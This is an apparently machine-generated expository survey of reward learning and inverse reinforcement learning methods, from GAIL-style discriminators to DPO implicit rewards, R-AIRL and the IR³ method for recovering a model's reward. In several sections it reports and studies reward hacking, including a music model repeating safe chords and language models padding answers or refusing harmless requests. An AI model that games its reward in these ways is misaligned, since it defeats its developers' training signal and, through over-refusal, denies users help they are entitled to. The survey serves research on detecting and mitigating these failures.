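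Zhou and Li therefore train a policy to minimise its worst-case regret over a set of candidate rewards. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best available policy under a given reward. If the robot delivers slowly, its regret is 3 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. If it stops at the door, its regret is 0 under reward 1 and 6 under reward 2. The robot should deliver slowly, because its worst-case regret is then 3 rather than 6.

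Their method, which first appeared in *PAGAR* (2023), approximates this with two policies. The first learns to maximise the current reward, which shows how much reward is achievable. The algorithm then looks for a reward that fits the demonstrations but makes the second policy score as far below the first as possible, and trains the second policy to close that gap.

With ten demonstrations from one maze layout, PAGAR learned better policies in three other layouts than GAIL and two other imitation methods did. On continuous control tasks, its main advantage over f-IRL was that it needed fewer iterations. PAGAR's guarantee holds only if the candidate set contains task-aligned rewards and some policy has low regret across the set. Nobody knows in advance which rewards are aligned, so users have to tune the size of the set. PAGAR also produces a policy that works under many rewards, so it doesn't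 provide a single reward to reuse.

### Irrelevant features

A discriminator can also tell the learner from the expert by features that have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. One task was to lift a red block, and a second version added two blocks that the arm could ignore. The table gives the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200.

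| Method | Without extra blocks | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |

Early stopping restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays high, so the learner's successes rarely enter the data as non-expert behaviour. This wasn't enough once the extra blocks were in the scene. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the learner's episodes from the first frame. The learner couldn't change those positions, so the discriminator could tell its episodes from the expert's however it lifted the red block.

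Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the learner's episodes started from the demonstrated positions. When Żołna and colleagues gave the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as coming from the learner.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. An ideal discriminator's density ratio includes every difference between the two sets of data, and once the learner moves like the expert, only the irrelevant differences are left.

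Żołna and colleagues propose TRAIL, which penalises the discriminator if it can tell the first ten frames of expert episodes from the first ten of the learner's. Hardly any task behaviour has happened by then, so any difference must be irrelevant. This requires knowing which frames are uninformative. TRAIL also needed random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

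### Rewards for surviving or quitting

Even if the discriminator detects a hack, the lower reward may not discourage it. The agent usually receives no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 for every later step. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it has a *survival bias*, meaning that continuing an episode always earns at least as much reward as ending it. The alternative, log D, is never positive, so it has a *termination bias* towards ending the episode quickly.

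Suppose an agent needs ten steps to reach a goal in a room with lava. Reaching the goal or touching the lava ends the episode, and episodes last at most 100 steps. The discriminator outputs 0.5 on the expert's path and 0.1 for anything else, and γ = 1.

| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal in 10 steps | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| Wandering for 100 steps | 10.5 | −230.3 | −219.7 |
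| Stepping into the lava at once | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The discriminator correctly rates wandering and entering the lava as unlike the expert. Even so, the first reward favours wandering, the second favours entering the lava, and only the log-odds favour reaching the goal.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how general survival bias is. They consider an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one without finishing. If the expert's path has p steps, the last step is worth γᵖ⁻¹R, while alternating forever is worth γᵖR/(1 − γ²). Alternating is worth more than finishing if γ is above about 0.618, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

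The experiments used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends an episode early. In the other three, the agent can also end an episode early by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
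| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The reward in the third row uses no information about the expert. It is -0.69 at every step, and in Empty the agent reached the goal every time because that was the only way to stop the penalty. A policy can therefore seem to have learned the expert's goal when it has only responded to the sign of the reward.

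GAIL's usual reward failed in all five environments because of survival bias. The evidence on termination bias is weaker, since log D with a trained discriminator did nearly as well as the log-odds. The log-odds can also fail. If the discriminator recognises the learner by irrelevant features and outputs 0.3 even on the path to the goal, the ten steps to the goal give a total reward of −8.5. Stepping into the lava gives −2.2, so the learner again gets more reward from the lava than from the goal.

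### Live accompaniment

The strongest evidence for co-training comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody when it doesn't know what the musician will play next. The model first learned to predict the chords in existing songs. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using frozen reward models that judged how well the chords fit the melody, plus penalties for faults such as long silences and repeated chords.

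The model hacked these rewards by repeating a small set of safe chords, which fit the melody well but were dull to play with. A penalty for moving too far from a second pretrained model did not prevent this.

In their method, GAPT, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in the songs, and rewarded the model with −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. Each sequence receives a single score, so the model can't increase this reward just by generating a longer sequence. A separate penalty discourages stopping early.

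The harmony score measures how often the melody note belongs to the current chord, and the diversity score roughly counts the distinct patterns among the chord sequences. These are the results on melodies from the test set and from a collection the chord model had not trained on.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
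| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored diversity to about the level of the original songs without reducing harmony. Over three training runs, test-set diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. However, the diversity score uses an encoder from one of the reward models, so it is not fully independent of what the policy was trained to maximise.

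Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated GAPT above ReaLchords, an earlier system without a discriminator, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Both differences were statistically significant. GAPT also had the highest average rating for how well its harmony matched, but Wu and colleagues do not report a significant difference on that question. ReaLchords was trained on less varied data and without an entropy bonus, so the discriminator may not account for the whole improvement.

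The discriminator did not stop every hack. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the model produced sequences that broke the format for starting and holding chords. Real songs never break this format, so the discriminator should have detected the difference easily. The hack may have persisted because −log(1 − D) can't fall below 0. When the discriminator detects a hack, the model loses the reward for realism but gets no further penalty, so the hack can still increase the total reward if it raises the other rewards enough.

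Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test set from 0.497 to 0.456 and slightly reduced diversity. Showing the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also made the results worse, perhaps because it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords.

Timing the discriminator's updates is also difficult. A discriminator that learns too quickly gives everything the policy does a low reward, so Wu and colleagues limited how often theirs learned. For the first 200 of 1,000 policy updates, they updated it once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average realism reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a discriminator output of about 0.63. This happened 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates, so the policy was usually training on a temporarily frozen reward. A hack that the discriminator rated at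 0.6 would earn a reward of 0.92 and, if the whole batch scored the same, would never trigger a discriminator update.

### What remains after co-training

A small example shows what co-training can and cannot do. Suppose a policy in a single state receives a task reward R(a) plus the log-odds log(π_E(a)/π(a)) from an ideal discriminator. Training settles when every action earns the same total, since otherwise the policy would move towards the better-paid actions and their log-odds would fall. The policy is then

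π(a) proportional to π_E(a) exp R(a).

The expert uses a standard action 98% of the time and each of two rare actions 1% of the time. One rare action is a hack and the other is a real improvement, but each earns a task reward of 3.

| Action | Expert | Task reward | Learner after training | Log-odds | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0 | 70.9% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Hack | 1% | 3 | 14.5% | −2.68 | 0.32 |
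| Improvement | 1% | 3 | 14.5% | −2.68 | 0.32 |

Without the discriminator, the learner would never choose the standard action and could hack every time. Co-training limits the hack to 14.5%, but it limits the improvement just as much, because both are equally unlike the expert's behavior. This keeps the learner close to the demonstrations, which is useful when the expert is good and the task reward is unreliable, but it makes the expert harder to surpass.

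If we freeze the discriminator and train a new policy on the same total reward, every action earns 0.32, so even a policy that always hacks is optimal. The discriminator limited the first policy's hacking only because the penalty would have grown if that policy had hacked more often. With the discriminator frozen, the penalty stays the same however often the new policy hacks.

A discriminator can keep correcting the learner and still leave a reusable reward if it compares something other than the learner and the expert. In DrS, the positive examples are successful attempts and the negative ones are failures, so a hack that fails at the task stays among the negatives however good the policy becomes. For tasks with several stages, the reward is

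k + ⅓ tanh(discriminator output for stage k),

where k is the number of the current stage. The second term always lies between −⅓ and ⅓, so reaching a later stage always earns more than staying in an earlier one.

*DrS* tested these rewards on three kinds of robot manipulation, with more than 1,000 variants. New policies trained on the frozen rewards learned unseen variants better than policies trained on a simple success signal, and on some tasks they did about as well as policies trained on rewards written by engineers. For opening a cabinet door, the engineers' reward took over 100 lines of code, while DrS needed only two yes-or-no tests, for whether the robot had grasped the handle and whether the door was open far enough. Someone still has to write those tests, which specify part of the goal that IRL is meant to infer from demonstrations.

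## Rewards in language models

A language model writes a response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. This makes it a policy in the same sense as the driver's. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The dynamics append that token to the text, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker. Language-model training usually applies no discount, so γ = 1.

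### When the next state contains the action

A text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The next state s′ therefore contains both the current state s and the action a, so we can rewrite any reward r(s,a) as a reward on s′ alone. For example, we can replace a reward of 1 for writing "Paris" after "The capital of France is" with a reward of 1 for the text "The capital of France is Paris".

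Restricting the reward to states therefore keeps nothing out here, not even the expert's log-probability, which is also a function of the next state.

The restriction is also less necessary because appending a token has the same dynamics in every task. (If the model talks to a user or runs a program, the next state also contains text the model didn't write, so the dynamics can change.) People who reuse a reward usually change the prompts or the model that writes the answers, so the reward's dependence on the states visited matters more than its dependence on the dynamics.

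The rewards of individual tokens remain ambiguous because texts do not satisfy Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition. Two texts are linked only if they differ just in the last token. As in the room with two exits, we can shift reward between an unfinished text and its one-token continuations without changing the total for any finished answer. The ambiguity does not harm a policy trained on complete answers, but it can mislead someone who uses the token scores to find the step where an argument went wrong.

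### The reward inside a preference-trained model

Developers often train language models on a reward learned from comparisons between responses, much as McKinney and colleagues did with segments of behaviour. A penalty keeps the language model close to a *reference model*, π_ref, which is usually the same model before this training. For a prompt x and a complete response y, the language model maximises the average of

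r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy formula with the reference model as the starting point. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this equation to skip the reward model. Under the same preference model, only the difference between the two responses' rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and minimises

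−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The model's *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), is defined in terms of its current policy π, so any change to the policy changes the reward. Unlike GAIL's log-odds, the implicit reward for a response rises as the policy makes it more likely.

We can freeze an implicit reward by saving a copy of the model. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt, and we train new policies on the frozen reward, starting from the same reference model.

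| Answer | Reference model | Saved model | Frozen reward ÷ β | New policy, same β | New policy, half of β | New policy, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | −0.18 | 50% | 37% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 0.69 | 20% | 36% | 100% |

With the original penalty, the new policy reproduces the saved model exactly, so the reward passes the retraining test for the same reason that log π_E does. Without the penalty, the new policy always gives answer C, which the saved model gives only a fifth of the time. This happens because the frozen reward is highest for the answer whose probability grew most in training, which is not always the most probable answer.

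Rafailov and colleagues also work out what this reward means for a single token. With the penalty included, the soft equations become

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

β log π*(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Substituting the first into the second gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

so the implicit reward of a token is its true reward plus potential shaping. Over a whole response, the values cancel except for V at the prompt, which plays the part of β log Z(x). A token can score well long before any true reward arrives, if it improves the prospects of the answer. But V also depends on β and the reference model, so the same token can score differently under another reference model even when the goal is the same.

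### How well implicit rewards judge new text

The usual alternative to an implicit reward is an *explicit reward model*. It produces a score by applying one linear function to the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes for a prompt and response. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit rewards on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, measuring how often each reward ranked the preferred response first. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new examples from the training dataset, and in over 90% of those on other datasets. The differences were modest, as the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

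Even so, the choice of reward affected later training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model with two more rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote new responses, and the researchers used either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the better ones. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

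One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must both recognise good answers and produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that this explanation fails. An implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, that factor is 148. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion tries, the trained model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and still give a correct answer at most about once in 7 million tries.

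They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, where solutions are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although the model behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each reward encodes the preferences in its training data. Consider one-token answers to the question "Is the moon smaller than the earth?" In the training data, "Yes" is preferred to "No", and "Correct" and "Wrong" never appear. If the hidden representations stay fixed, a DPO update raises the raw score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" by the same amount, and does not change the raw scores of other tokens. The table shows the result after the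 two scores have moved by 2 each, with β = 1. For the explicit reward, suppose the hidden representation is a single number, 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Correct", −0.9 for "Wrong" and −1 for "No", and the trained reward is twice that number.

| Answer | Reference model | After DPO | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 92.1% | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| No | 40% | 1.7% | −3.17 | −2.0 |
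| Correct | 10% | 3.1% | −1.17 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | 10% | 3.1% | −1.17 | −1.8 |

As training raises the probability of "Yes", "Correct" and "Wrong" lose the same share of their probability, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance. The explicit reward ranks them correctly if the representation puts words with similar meanings close together.

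An implicit reward can do worse than guessing on longer responses. Razin and colleagues calculate how an update on one response changes the reward of another. If the two responses have different tokens in similar places, and each token would have been likely in the other's place, the update tends to push their rewards in opposite directions. Rewarding a phrasing can then lower the reward of its paraphrase, and penalising the phrasing can raise it.

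One experiment tested this by training both kinds of reward to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, an almost complete reversal of the preference.

The effect is smaller on realistic data, and the explicit reward is not always more accurate. The next table gives accuracies averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat data, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and "new subject" means mathematics and code.

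| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit reward's accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance on mathematics problems from another collection. But the implicit reward did ten points better when rewards trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The token mechanism does not explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work.

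In further tests, neither the reference term nor the use of representations from the middle of a response explained the gap. Sensitivity to wording is probably the most serious weakness for someone who wants to reuse a reward, because a different model will usually express the same content in different words.

### Learning a reward from worked solutions

Adversarial methods can learn a separate reward for language models from demonstrations alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents one such method, R-AIRL, which learns from solutions with the reasoning written out. Unlike AIRL, R-AIRL does not build the learner's probabilities into the discriminator. Its reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D), the log-odds of an ordinary classifier whose input is the text up to that token.

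R-AIRL differs from GAIL in its data. A discriminator that separated the expert's solutions from the learner's could do so by style, so R-AIRL counts a learner's solution as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negatives are the learner's other solutions, plus copies of expert solutions with inserted errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign changed to a minus. These copies provide examples of mistakes in the expert's style even after the learner makes few mistakes itself.

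In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model solved 31% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without the agreement rule and 56% with it. The rule also raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and using all the inserted errors raised it further to 0.54. The inserted errors barely changed the trained model's own score, but they made the reward better at choosing among several answers.

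The sparse version of R-AIRL scores only the last token, the interval version scores every fifteenth token, and the dense version scores every token. In the sparse and interval versions, each unscored token receives the score of the next scored one. The algorithm then averages the rewards over the response, compares this average with those of other responses to the same prompt, and applies the result equally to every token, so even in the dense version the training signal does not show which token to change.

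The dense reward depends on the learner's policy in a way that the sparse reward mostly doesn't. With an ideal classifier, D is the share of positive examples among solutions that begin with the same text. For text that only the learner writes, this share is the learner's chance of reaching the expert's answer from that point. If a weak learner succeeds from some halfway point 30% of the time, the reward there is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. If a stronger learner succeeds 90% of the time, the reward for the same text is 2.20. At the last token, the answer is already written, so the learner's future choices no longer matter.

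Fanconi and colleagues add several safeguards against unstable training. They train the discriminator alone for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn. They then update it three times for each policy update so that it can keep up, and draw its examples from a buffer of the 50 most recent batches. They also clip extreme rewards, but this made little difference. With the other safeguards in place, a small model solved between 52% and 58% of the GSM8K problems under six clipping settings, and the setting with no clipping tied for the best score.

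The main experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved with a single answer, from the paper's revised version. The baseline, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to predict the tokens of the expert's solutions and is the equivalent of behavioural cloning. The last column gives results for reinforcement learning that checks final answers against an external source.

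| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

The gains were smaller on a medical dataset and on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects. The best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but this compares the best of three R-AIRL results with a single baseline result. Llama3.1-8B did worse with R-AIRL on both the medical dataset and MMLU-Pro.

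Checking answers worked better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations. This is a problem for R-AIRL because agreement with a correct demonstration already checks the answer. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from that check rather than from anything the discriminator inferred about reasoning.

Training also showed signs of reward hacking. The learned reward sometimes rose without any lasting improvement in the share of problems solved, more often in the denser versions. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in classifying individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. The dense reward also depends on the learner's future success, so it changes as the policy changes, which may add to the problem.

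### Ranking answers with the frozen reward

After training, Fanconi and colleagues froze the reward and used it to pick the best of 16 answers to each question. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The policy that dense training had damaged most improved the most, from 38.4% to 55.7%, but remained well below the supervised baseline. The other gains ranged from 0.1 to 10.7 percentage points, and the one loss was 1 point. Majority voting became more competitive as the number of answers grew, and voting weighted by the reward did best overall.

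In those tests, the reward ranked answers from the policy it had trained with. A separate test used rewards trained with Llama3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B on each of the three datasets to rank answers from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. All 18 combinations of reward and target dataset did better than picking an answer at random, including those where the reward had been trained on a different dataset. The gains reached 12.1 points with the Llama reward and 13.0 with the Qwen3 reward.

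This is good evidence that the reward is useful apart from the policy it was learned with, but ranking is an easier test than retraining. A policy in training can search for text that exploits the reward's errors, while a ranker can only choose among 16 answers that another model wrote without reference to the reward. The transfer results therefore don't show whether a new policy could train on the frozen reward without hacking it.

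The token scores can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. The highest success rate was 86.1%, for the interval reward with Llama3.1-8B, but chance would have given about 56% because each interval covers 15 tokens. The dense reward gives stronger evidence because it located the change to within one token in 48% to 66% of cases, against about 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had trained on the same kinds of inserted error, so the test is weaker evidence that the scores can find mistakes models make on their own.

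### Recovering a reward from a finished model

An auditor may want to know what reward a model was trained on. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward by comparing the finished model, π_E, with the baseline model before reinforcement learning, π₀. The method needs samples from both models but not the original reward or the training records.

For each prompt, they collect one response from the finished model and four from the baseline. A separate network R then learns to pick out the finished model's response, giving each candidate a probability proportional to exp R. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x). If the finished model writes one response three times as often as the baseline does, and another a quarter as often, the first is twelve times as likely to be the one from the finished model. An ideal network therefore computes

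R(x,y) = log(π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Apart from the factor β, this reward is the same function as DPO's implicit reward, but a separate network stores it, so changing the reward does not require changing a policy. A GAIL discriminator estimates the same kind of ratio, but with the learner in place of the fixed baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, the reward does not depend on a learner's current policy, though it still depends completely on the finished model and the baseline.

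Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained on five known rewards. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although they claim in the paper's introduction that it was at least 0.89 for every configuration. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order 84% to 88% of the time.

In a retraining test, new policies trained on the inferred reward nearly matched the finished models, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. In a comparison of methods, the finished model scored 4.55 on the true reward, the new policy 4.41 and the baseline 2.15. But the new policies started from the same baseline as the finished models and used the same training settings. Under those conditions, the log-ratio reproduces the finished model whatever the true reward was, as the three-answer example showed. The test confirms that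 the network estimated the log-ratio well, but not that the reward would work for a different model.

Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking by breaking the inferred reward into parts. They apply a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to the layer just before the score. Because the score is a linear function of that layer, each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount of reward. They treat a feature as suspect if it adds reward on known examples of hacking and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual average.

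In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this procedure flagged 22 features, for habits such as restating a point or adding needless caveats. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including ones for stock refusals and hedging. The flagged features' total contribution then served as a detector, scoring a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hack. The figure was 68% to 72% for the reward the models had trained on, and 58% to 79% for simple rules based on properties such as length.

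Beigi and colleagues then trained the models further with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In a synthetic test with a known true reward, the gap between the exploited reward and the true one shrank from 1.86 to 0.41. The best competing method reduced it to 1.08.

The method works only after training has finished, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hack, so someone must already suspect the problem. The inferred reward cannot supply those labels because it reflects everything that training changed, whether or not the developers wanted the change. It also omits habits that the baseline and the finished model share. If both pad their answers equally, padding does not change the ratio and so does not affect the inferred reward.
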